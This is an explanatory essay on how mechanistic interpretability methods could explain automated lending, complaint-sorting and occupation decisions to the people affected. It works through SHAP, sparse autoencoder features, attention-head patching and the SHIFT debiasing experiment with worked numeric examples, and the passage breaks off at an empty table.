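# What a Model's Internal Features and Circuits Could Tell a Person About a Decision Made on Them

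## What a refused applicant asks and what can be read out of a model

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to sort applicants. A model takes in a file about an applicant and returns a score. Someone at the organisation, or a cut-off set there in advance, turns the score into a yes or a no. If the model is a neural network, no programmer wrote the rule that links the file to the score. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers, often millions or billions, until the outputs fitted past examples, and the rule is spread across all of those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of such a network to work out what it does with its input. They can now describe parts of a single classification in ordinary words. The question here is how useful such a description would be to the person classified.

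When an automated system refuses someone's loan application, she may ask the lender which facts about her the system used and whether they changed the result. She may accept that the facts were accurate and decisive but still ask whether they should count against a borrower. She may also want to know which person or institution would defend that judgement if she objected.

### Four requests in one "why"

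A fact can enter a score without changing the decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. A model estimates the probability that she will fail to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. SHAP, a standard method for dividing a score among the inputs, starts from the model's average output of 0.4. It adds 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, then subtracts 0.1 for the stable job. The total is 0.8, and the lender refuses her.

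All three facts contributed to that score, and the stable job helped her. Whether the low income changed the result depends on the refusal threshold, which the paper does not give. Subtracting the income contribution leaves a score of 0.6, so low income would have changed the result if the lender refuses above 0.7, but not if it refuses above 0.5. This calculation is a little too simple, because SHAP averages over many comparisons and does not show what the model would output for the same woman with a higher salary.

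A counterfactual explanation addresses that more directly. It states how the output would change if certain inputs were different, for instance that the lender would have approved the loan had her income been $5,000 higher (Huang and Grote 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). To produce one, an algorithm typically searches for the smallest change to her file that flips the output. The result may help her plan her next application, but Huang and Grote think it a poor tool for discovering that the lender held the wrong data about her. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart 2026) makes a similar point about an applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. She knows the stated grounds but cannot check the figures behind them.

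None of this bears on whether two recent defaults ought to outweigh a stable job. Tajouri and colleagues use "explanation" for an account of how a decision came about and "justification" for reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person affected. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, a position paper by Kolářová and Schmude (2026), argues that affected people want both and that technical methods mostly supply explanations. Huang and Grote apply justification to the model as a whole, asking whether it is reliable and fair enough to use on anybody, and they place the burden of showing its reliability on developers and lenders. They acknowledge an opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. A refused borrower could reasonably ask for either kind of justification.

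*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes the evidence, which concerns how a decision arose, from the rule and the authority, which concern why it holds. Somebody at the lender chose to predict default, picked the training data, set the threshold and has (or lacks) the power to reverse a refusal, but measurements taken inside the network cannot identify that person.

There is some evidence that laypeople ask about all of these things. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retirees and care workers, about either a system that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for older people. Participants asked 31 questions about which inputs the system considers and why, nine about whether it was right to deploy it, and four about who was responsible. They asked six more about how it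 would handle a specific case, and several people had their own case in mind. But they were deciding whether somebody should adopt the system, not contesting a refusal, so the counts don't show what refused borrowers ask most. The researchers' catalogue has a single entry for what the system considers "and why", which suggests that people don't separate whether a fact was used from whether it should have been unless something prompts them to.

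### Causes and reasons

The word "reason" is similarly ambiguous, and philosophers have carefully distinguished its meanings. Suppose a town hall official, tired after a long day, refuses a café owner a permit for outdoor tables. She cites a rule that tables must leave a metre and a half of pavement clear.

Her tiredness is a cause of the refusal. If she had been rested, she would have telephoned the owner and suggested smaller tables. But she did not treat being tired as a point against the application. Her motivating reason, the consideration she acted on, was that the tables would leave too little pavement. A justifying reason counts in favour of the decision, whether or not it influenced her. If the plans do leave only a metre, her motivating reason is also a justifying reason. If she misread them and there are two metres to spare, she still acted for a reason, but it was a bad one. If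 the tables would have blocked a fire exit and she never noticed, that fact justifies the refusal although it played no part in her decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out these distinctions, using the standard philosophical term "normative reason" for a justifying one. On most of the accounts it surveys, an agent can act for a reason only if she in some way believes or knows it. The official believed something about the pavement, but whether anything inside a classifier could meet that condition is disputed. Interpretability researchers measure causes, namely which internal quantities were large on a given file and what difference they made to the output.

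### From a file to a score

Suppose the loan file is a page of text. Software cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total; a common choice turns negative totals into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and the whole list of numbers at a given point in the network is an internal state. (Language models also have components that move information from one word to another.)

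*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) uses image classifiers as an illustration. Their early layers pick out edges and curves, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The last layer produces one raw number for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a lending model, raw outputs of 1.4 for "will default" and 0 for "will repay" become probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20, and the lender compares the 0.80 with its threshold.

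Anyone with access to the network can print every number in this process, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Rabiza points out that a neuron's arithmetic is plain, but a neuron viewed alone does not show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Kästner and Crook note in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that components take on specialised roles in training that programmers do not usually anticipate, so there is no design document to consult. Many neurons are also active on several unrelated things. A high activation on a loan file might go with an overdraft, or with the name of a seaside town. The usual explanation is that networks represent far more patterns than they have neurons, so each pattern is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many patterns. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), crowdworkers rated the neurons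 of a small language model as significantly less interpretable than the alternative units described below.

Some neurons are readable, and reading them can help explain a model's output. Kästner and Crook describe how researchers fooled CLIP, an image model, by sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, which changed the model's output from apple to phone. A map of the influential parts of the picture would have highlighted the label without explaining why a written word could override the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which let them predict what other labels would do. A borrower who learns only which line of her file mattered has the equivalent of the map, and still doesn't know why that line mattered.

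### Splitting an internal state into features

If patterns are spread over many neurons, the sensible unit to look for is a direction, a line in the space of possible internal states along which one attribute varies. Moving a state along a direction changes many neurons at once in fixed proportions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them:

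x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the internal state, the list of numbers at some point in the model. Each v is a feature direction, which stays the same for every file. Each f(x) is that feature's activation on this particular file, which is zero for nearly all features. The constant b is a starting point that is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of x that the features and the constant don't reproduce.

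Real states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses a state x with only two, (2.9, 1.2). One feature is active, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and activation 3, so it contributes 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8). Adding a constant of (0.4, −0.5) gives (2.8, 1.3), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1).

Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the state closely, but with a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty makes close reproduction harder, but it pushes most activations to zero, which keeps the list of active features for any one input short enough for a person to read. Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoder 64 times as many features as the state has numbers, so each feature can be specific. Statisticians often call the columns of a loan file "features" too, but in interpretability research the word means one of these internal patterns.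 In that usage, income is an input, and a pattern that tends to appear when a text mentions irregular earnings is a feature.

In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the remainder accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the internal states, a share they call relatively significant. When they removed the remainders from the main channel that runs through the model's layers, the model performed much worse. The model therefore depends on information in the remainder, which by definition the features don't capture. An account of a refusal in terms of named features leaves that part out unless it lists the remainder as an unexplained contributor, as Marks and colleagues do.

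The autoencoder produces numbered, unnamed directions. To name one, researchers commonly collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model reads them and proposes a phrase that fits. If the top twenty texts all mention arrears, the phrase might be "missed payment". Marks and colleagues label a feature by what activates it or by its effects later in the model.

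A feature's label, such as "missed payment", is an observer's hypothesis, and it can be wrong. It may fit the texts that activate the feature most strongly but not those that activate it moderately. For example, the feature might be moderately active on any letter from a debt adviser, even one to a client who has never missed a payment. Observers can test the label by writing new texts and checking whether the activation rises as the label would lead them to expect. Without such a test, a lender who reports that "missed payment" was active on an applicant's file is passing on someone's summary of other people's texts. The applicant's bank records are the place to check whether she missed a payment.

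### Present and used

A list of active features still leaves open what any of them did. To find out, researchers intervene: they set an internal value by hand, let the rest of the computation run and observe how the output changes. Removing a feature in this way is called ablation. The size of the change is the indirect effect. For a single file x, an output m (the default score, say) and an internal value a that the researcher sets to zero, Marks and colleagues write:

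indirect effect = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

The indirect effect of an internal value is the output after that value is changed, minus the original output. The value is set to zero unless there are two inputs to compare, in which case it is set to the value it takes on the other input. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output is the model's preference for "are" over "is" as the next word. A neuron with a large indirect effect on that pair strongly influences which verb the model produces.

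In a hypothetical loan file, the model gives an applicant a default score of 0.80, the lender refuses anyone above 0.60, and three features are active. Setting "missed payment" to zero lowers the score to 0.55, an indirect effect of −0.25, and turns the refusal into an approval. Setting "temporary contract" to zero lowers the score to 0.74, so the model used that feature, but removing it alone would not have changed the decision. Setting "formal English" to zero leaves the score at 0.80, so on this test the model did not use that feature for the score, even though it was active. From the list of active features alone, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that her formal English activated a feature in the model, but not that it counted for or against her.

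Even the largest of these effects needs to be described carefully. Zeroing "missed payment" in the middle of the network is not the same as giving the model the file of a borrower who never missed one, because the words are still in the file and other features may still respond to them. The lender could say that the refusal depended on this feature, but it would have to run the model on an altered file to say that the applicant would have got the loan with a clean record. The result can also change depending on whether the feature is set to zero, to its average over many applicants or to its value for one approved applicant, because each is a different comparison. A zero effect from removing one feature doesn't quite establish that the model ignored the information, because a second feature may carry the same information and compensate.

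Measuring indirect effects directly takes a separate run for each feature, and a model can have many thousands, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an internal value starts to change. The fastest version covers every feature at once with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most components but too low for some in the earliest layers, where they used a slower method that takes gradients at ten points between the old value and the new one. A feature's published influence may therefore be an estimate that nobody has confirmed by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

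Features also act on one another. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts, and the connections among them, that accounts for a given behaviour. Marks and colleagues traced a circuit in which some features detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb form.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output for one input. It is usually drawn using a more readable substitute for the original network. Because each graph covers a single application, one lender's model can produce quite different graphs for two refused applicants.

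## A customer complaint classified by a handful of attention heads

Marks and colleagues built their circuit from readable features. Earlier researchers mostly used a language model's built-in components, especially its attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, three researchers at the American lender Discover Financial Services, made an early attempt to apply this kind of analysis to finance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2024), they studied how a small language model judges whether a customer's complaint describes a breach of fair-lending law.

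Fair-lending laws forbid American lenders to treat people worse for reasons such as race, sex, marital status or income from public assistance. Lenders check complaints for signs of such treatment, and a model could do the first round of sorting. The decision about the complainant is then whether anyone reviews her case as possible discrimination.

Golgoon and colleagues wrote their own complaints instead of using real ones, and gave them to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model is tiny compared with current ones. They chose it for simplicity and did not train it for the task. In one example, a customer says on the phone that a lender refused her request for a higher credit limit because she is a single mother. The prompt then asks whether this is a fair-lending violation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The researchers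 compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

### What an attention head does

A language model keeps a separate internal state for each word or piece of a word in a text. Every layer adds to these states, so the state at any position is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. An attention head adds to the state at one position using information from the states at that position and earlier ones.

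At the receiving position, the head computes a list of numbers called a query. At every position it can draw on, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It then measures how well the query matches each key, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

weights = softmax(q·k₁/√d, q·k₂/√d, …)

output = weight₁·v₁ + weight₂·v₂ + …

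Here q is the query, each k is a key, each v is a value, and d is the length of the query. Dividing by √d stops long queries from producing extreme weights.

Suppose an attention head at the final question mark gives a weight of 0.7 to "mother", 0.2 to "single" and 0.1 to everything else. Most of what the head adds at the question mark comes from "mother". The weights don't show what information it took from that word, which could be the word's meaning, its grammatical role or its place at the end of a sentence.

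GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

On some tasks, attention heads do things that anyone can understand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, some steer later heads away from the repeated name, and some (including head 9.6) copy the remaining name to the output. Golgoon and colleagues borrowed their methods from this study.

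### Reading each head's direct contribution

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the final state, entry by entry, with a fixed list of numbers for that word and adding up the products. Since the final state is a sum of what the components added, the score splits into one share per component. The method is called direct logit attribution. For a head whose addition to the state is o:

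direct contribution = o · (u_Yes − u_No)

where u_Yes and u_No are the fixed lists for the two words. In an invented case with only two numbers, a head adds (0.5, −0.2) and the difference between the lists is (0.6, 0.1). The head contributes 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 to the lead of "Yes" over "No". (The model also rescales the final state before this step, which makes the real calculation less tidy.)

Golgoon and colleagues applied the method to eight complaints. On average, the logit for "Yes" was 0.81 higher than the logit for "No", which made "Yes" a little over twice as probable. But "Yes" had a probability of only about 3 per cent, with most of the rest spread over many other words. "Yes" was also the right answer for all eight complaints, so GPT-2 Small may simply favour "Yes" after a question of this form.

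Heads 11.4, 8.9 and 6.3 made the largest positive contributions, and heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 made the largest negative ones. An account that mentions only heads omits a good part of the calculation, because ordinary neurons in layers 2 and 4 also raised the lead considerably and those in layer 10 reduced it.

Direct attribution also leaves out a head's effects through later components. A head in layer 5 could have a large indirect effect on the answer through a head in layer 10 and still show a direct contribution near zero.

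### Swapping activations between two prompts

To capture those effects, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run. They wrote four pairs of prompts. In one original prompt, James has a credit score of 600 and qualifies for a loan of $80,000, while Mary has the same income and a score of 800 but qualifies for only $40,000. The question is whether this is a gender-based fair-lending violation. In the altered version, Mary becomes Joe and "she" becomes "he", so the answer should change to "No". The other pairs replace James with Dan, Sam or Tim.

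The researchers ran the model on the altered prompt, but with one head's output copied in from the original run, and let the later layers recompute. They then measured how far the answer moved back towards "Yes":

patching score = (lead after the swap − lead on altered prompt) / (lead on original prompt − lead on altered prompt)

For the James pair, the lead of "Yes" was 0.010 on the original prompt and −0.207 on the altered one. If copying one head's output moved the lead to −0.10, that head would score about 0.5. A negative score means the copying pushed the answer further towards "No".

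Among the late heads, 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 had large positive scores, and 9.6 and 10.6 had large negative ones. Several early heads also had large positive or negative scores. Head 10.2's effect came mainly from its values, meaning the information it carried, rather than from where its attention weights fell. When the researchers patched whole states instead of single heads, the positions that mattered most were the second applicant's name, the word "She", the word "gender" and the end of the prompt.

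These findings are causal, but the signal is very faint. The average lead of "Yes" on the Mary prompts was only 0.09. Replacing James with Sam, which has no bearing on whether Mary suffered discrimination, raised the lead from 0.010 to 0.164. That shift of 0.154 is nearly as large as the 0.168 shift from changing Mary to Joe in the Tim pair. The next steps Golgoon and colleagues list include finding prompts with larger differences and tracing a complete circuit.

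Head 10.7 lowered the score for "Yes" on the eight complaints and raised it in the patching experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the prompts and measurements differ. For example, a head might subtract 0.5 from the lead of "Yes" on the Joe prompt and 0.4 on the Mary prompt. Its direct contribution would be negative on both, but copying its Mary output into the Joe run would raise the lead by 0.1. A lender who reports that head 10.7 "counted towards a violation" would have to state what the head's effect was measured against.

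### The same heads on other tasks

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 mainly lowers the scores of words that already appear in the text and that earlier layers predict will come next. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score for a second "love". This behaviour, which is unrelated to lending law, accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

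Most heads are harder to summarise. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had features that all seemed related, so the researchers estimate that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two unrelated jobs. They call the method a rough heuristic, but they checked head 10.2 separately by ablation. Removing it damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in its layer.

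| Head | Direct contribution to "Yes" (eight complaints) | Effect of the swap (four loan pairs) | Role found in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | raises | not singled out | follows verbs after a comma (Kissane and colleagues) |
| 9.6 | not singled out | lowers | copies names (Wang and colleagues) |
| 10.2 | not singled out | raises | copies digits, completes web addresses (Kissane and colleagues) |
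| 10.6 | not singled out | lowers | responds to official titles (Kissane and colleagues) |
| 10.7 | lowers | raises | holds down repeated words (McDougall and colleagues) |
| 11.3 | not singled out | raises | tracks long-range context (Kissane and colleagues) |

Two of these heads turned up again when Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, patched GPT-2 Small on general financial sentences, such as one about whether a company's share price will rise when its revenue grows. Head 10.7 again pushed towards the right answer and head 9.6 against it, so it seems unlikely that either is specific to discrimination.

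Tatsat and Shater then turned to sparse autoencoders, as much of the field has. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that circuits built from parts with several meanings are dense and hard to read. Patching is still used. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patches whole layers, using 1,034 pairs of prompts to locate where in a model gender-associated wording changes the output, and reports the largest effects in early layers.

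### What the complainant could be told

Suppose the lender had used this model on the single mother's complaint and the pattern from the eight examples held for hers. It could truthfully write to her:

The model gave "Yes, this is a violation" a higher score than "No". Attention heads 11.4 and 8.9 in the later layers and head 6.3 in the middle layers raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No". Heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 lowered it.

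The lender could not also say that head 10.2 changed the result, because the patching experiment used different prompts and a different question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

The lender could carefully repeat the experiment on her own complaint after the model had answered "No", and might find that changing the output of head 10.2 alone would have turned the answer into "Yes". This would be a correct causal finding about her case, but she could not use it. She wants to know which part of her complaint mattered, and the head's number does not identify it. The lender could list the words that received most of the head's weight, but not what the head carried from them. Nor could she have made a phone call that kept the complaint the same and changed only that head's output. So she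 would have nothing to correct and no better way to word her complaint next time.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act determines whether a lender may count being a single mother against a customer who wants a higher credit limit. The prompt names the Act, but no experiment has shown that any of these heads applies it. If the customer wants someone to defend the decision not to review her case, she needs the name of a person in the compliance department.

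The finding that would mean most to her is that replacing Mary with Joe changed the favoured answer from "Yes" to "No" in all four pairs. Anyone can understand this result, and getting it doesn't require analysing attention heads. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses the same kind of test on loan applications, with pairs written to differ in one concept and as little else as possible.

### What an auditor could check for her

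An engineer might reply that nobody designed this analysis for complainants, but that they can still benefit when engineers use it, as a hospital patient benefits when a technician reads the scanner's service manual. I think this is right, though incomplete, and the benefit can be fairly specific.

One of the eight complaints comes from a customer who says the lender quoted a higher rate "because I'm black". *Aligned but Blind* (2025) describes a patching test that measures whether Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters process an ambiguous "black" more like a race or more like a colour. The version with alignment training, which is meant to make a model's behaviour more acceptable, processed the word more like a colour. An auditor who found the same thing in a complaints model would have grounds for having a person read every complaint with that wording.

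Internal tests can also catch what a comparison of outputs misses. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a language model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of White Americans. Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13 and 27.27 per cent. They then took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups and added large multiples of it, in the Black-associated direction, to the internal states for approved applications with White-associated names. In some middle layers, the largest multiple turned nearly all of the 32 approvals tested into refusals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

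The result shows that the model still holds information about race in a form that can change its decisions. It does not show that race decided any applicant's case, because the model never receives such an exaggerated signal in ordinary use. Comparing the outputs directly is more informative for individuals. The decision differed between the two names in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the White-associated name 12 times and the other name 10 times. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, but an auditor could rerun any real applicant's file with another name to see whether the decision changes.

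Showing that a model has no fault is harder than finding one. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 Small that start copying names only after somebody removes the heads that normally do it. As with compensating features, then, an auditor can't rule out a head's involvement just because removing it changes nothing. If the auditor does find a fault, the letter to the complainant need not mention heads. It could say that the system tends to miss complaints about marital status, that it missed hers, and who will now review it.

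## An occupation classifier described by 67 readable features

Marks and colleagues built a classifier that decides whether a short biography describes a professor or a nurse. They found that it relied heavily on gender, and they removed most of that reliance by hand. Most of the features in their experiment respond to ordinary words such as "he" or "nurse", so an applicant could recognise them, unlike "head 10.2".

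The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that labels each one with the person's profession and gender. The researchers trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by learning to recognise either profession or gender. They tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

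The classifier consists of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and a small add-on. The researchers ran each biography through the language model and averaged its internal states from the second-to-last layer over all the words. They trained the add-on to turn a weighted sum of these averages into a probability of "nurse". They did not change the language model, so any information about gender was already in its states, and the add-on came to depend on it.

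### What the three scores measure

Profession accuracy is the percentage of test biographies that the classifier assigns to the right profession. Guessing would score 50%, and the original classifier scored 61.9%.

Gender accuracy compares the same answers with the gender labels, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50, so a high number is bad. The original scored 87.4.

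Worst-group accuracy is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups has the lowest. It was 24.4.

The first two scores are enough to work out how different people fared. Let *a* be the average accuracy for the two groups in the training data (male professors and female nurses) and *b* the average for the other two:

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

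With scores of 0.619 and 0.874, *a* is about 0.99 and *b* about 0.25. The classifier was nearly perfect on the kinds of people it had been trained on, but it misclassified roughly three-quarters of the rest. Its accuracy on the worst group was 24.4%, so its accuracy on the other group in that pair must have been about 24.6%. It therefore did about equally badly on male nurses and female professors, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

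### From 67 features to 12

The researchers call their repair SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts by finding the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, using this measure:

m(x) = −log C(y|x)

Here C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer y for biography x. The measure is zero when the classifier is certain and right, and grows as the correct answer becomes less probable. The researchers estimated each feature's indirect effect on this measure and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold, which gave a circuit of 67 features.

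The researchers then interpreted each feature by hand, using passages from the Pile (a large collection of general text) and the words whose probability changed most when they removed the feature. One feature activates on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another activates on "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse", and they kept it. Many respond to gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero.

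An optional last step retrains the add-on with those features removed. It uses the same examples of male professors and female nurses, so the researchers never needed a labelled example of a male nurse.

| Version of the classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
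| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

By the same arithmetic as before, removing the features lowered average accuracy for the favoured groups, male professors and female nurses, from about 99 to 92.5 per cent, and raised the average for the other two groups from about 25 to 84.5. The group at 76.0 must be either male nurses or female professors, with the other at about 93, but it isn't clear from the published scores which is which. After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data.

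The researchers' judgement also compared well with a method that had more information. That method removed the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced set, which requires gender labels. It gave the same overall accuracy as the researchers' own choices, but lower accuracy on the worst group.

They also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they couldn't interpret them. One influential neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence containing capitals or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the gender labels still left gender accuracy at 73.2%.

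The crowdworkers also rated the most influential features in this experiment as more interpretable than the most influential neurons, with averages of 81.5 and 36.0 out of 100. These crowdworkers were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so the labels may be less clear to a nurse who has never seen such a list.

### What the features leave out

SHIFT does not change the remainder, and even a small remainder can matter a good deal. In the neurons of the third layer, it makes up about 1 per cent of the variance, but using the features alone loses about 12 per cent of what those neurons contribute to predicting the next word. In the model's main channel after the second layer, the remainder makes up 15 per cent of the variance, but using the features alone loses only about 5 per cent of the channel's contribution.

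Nobody can judge whether an unlabelled remainder is relevant to the task. Some of the slight dependence on gender left after the removal may come from this remainder or from features whose effects fell below the threshold.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture more of what general autoencoders miss. They used five biographies to find similar text in the Pile, retrieved about eight million words and word pieces, and trained the autoencoders further on this text. At a low activation threshold, the number of active features rose from 602 to 908. The extra features accounted for some of the effect previously assigned to the remainder.

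Worst-group accuracy after removal was 88.5 with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0 with ordinary ones. After retraining, the advantage shrank to 89.5 against 89.0. Part of the gain may also come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues used a program to choose them, without reading them. The program tried removing between 1 and 200 of the features that most affected gender accuracy on balanced data, and used the number that gave the best profession accuracy. Their scores for ordinary autoencoders are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained by choosing features by human judgement, so the comparison may mix two selection methods.

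In another test, more relevant to an applicant, they cut the ordinary autoencoders to an eighth of their size, which discarded most of the features. Removing gender features then left gender accuracy at 68.2% and worst-group accuracy at 48.6%, and retraining raised the latter only to 57.1%. The classifier still depended on gender because too little of that dependence ran through features that anyone could switch off. If an organisation shows an applicant a list of features with no mention of gender, she can't conclude that gender played no part.

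### Larger models and harder tests

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Google models with roughly two and nine billion parameters. Greater size did not prevent the problem. Before any repair, the worst group scored 4.1 per cent on the smaller model and 23.4 per cent on the larger.

Removing the unwanted features brought gender accuracy close to 50% on both models, but accuracy on the worst groups was still 43.7% and 67.9%. The edited classifiers largely no longer relied on gender but made other mistakes. Retraining corrected most of these and raised worst-group accuracy to 92.4% and 90.3%, about the same as training on balanced data.

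A simpler method does nearly as well on these models. In concept bottleneck probing, researchers choose a list of relevant words and classify each biography by how close the model's internal representation of it is to each word. Marks and colleagues used 20 words, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The method's worst-group score was 67.7 on Pythia-70M, below SHIFT's, but 86.8 and 91.5 on the Gemma models. It doesn't require a list of 67 features, but someone has to decide at the outset what is relevant.

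The dataset may be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that success on this dataset does not meaningfully validate SHIFT, though it faults the test, not the method. Gender appears in these biographies largely through single words such as "she" or a first name, so deleting those words from the text might achieve much of the same result without looking inside the model. Social class would be harder to remove from a loan file, because it might show only in the combination of a postcode, a school and a way of writing, and there may be no single feature that corresponds to it.

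*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an automatic version of the experiment. A program removes the features most associated with the unwanted attribute, and the score is the fraction of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

Applied to the human choices on Pythia-70M, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

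In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this score on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. When the program removed 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. At the usual setting of ten features, the score fell with more training for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to rank autoencoders. The original result stands, since it concerns the classifier's accuracy. But removing features can make a classifier less biased even if their labels did not quite describe them.

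### Who decided that gender was irrelevant

The circuit consists of 67 features, their connections and the estimated sizes of their effects. None of these shows that the classifier shouldn't use gender. The effects measure how much each feature helped the classifier match its training labels, and gender helped a great deal in the training data.

Suppose someone else wanted to sort biographies by gender and happened to collect the same male professors and female nurses. She would label the men 0 and the women 1, just as Marks and colleagues labeled the professors and nurses, so the same training procedure would produce the same classifier and the same circuit. But she would remove the feature for "RN" and keep the one for "husband". The researchers did the opposite because they knew the classifier was supposed to identify professions. They write that the trouble with such signals is that they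 are unintended, not that they predict badly.

With automatic selection, people make this judgement earlier. Muhamed and colleagues used labels for an attribute that people had already identified as unwanted, and *SAEBench* does the same. Someone who reads the features has the advantage of not needing to suspect gender in advance, and may find that the classifier depends on something nobody had thought to test.

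Some features would be harder to judge than "he" or "RN". One might respond to mentions of a maternity ward, where nurses work but which may also appear more often in women's biographies. Two careful people could disagree about whether to keep it, and measuring its effect more precisely would not settle the matter. (Whether their judgement would justify a decision about anyone is a further question.)

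### A male nurse classified as a professor

A recruitment agency might use the original classifier to decide which vacancies to send people. A male nurse who keeps receiving university vacancies might then ask why the system classified him as a professor.

The published circuit describes a whole dataset, so it does not explain the decision about any one person. Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect at every word of a biography, added up those effects, and averaged the totals over many biographies. Averaging can hide a feature that was decisive for one person. If a feature has an effect of 3 in one biography out of 50 and none in the others, its average effect is 0.06, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, so the circuit does not include it.

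The researchers also computed the circuit on male professors and female nurses, so it contains no information from male nurses like him. The feature for "he" pushes the classifier towards "professor", which is right for a male professor but wrong for a male nurse. A feature that may have caused his misclassification therefore appears in the circuit as helpful.

To explain his case, the agency would have to compute indirect effects on his biography alone, removing one feature at a time at every word. A suitable measure is −log C(nurse | his biography), which is high when the classifier thinks "nurse" improbable. These numbers are invented:

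| Feature set to zero | Probability of "nurse" | Measure | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
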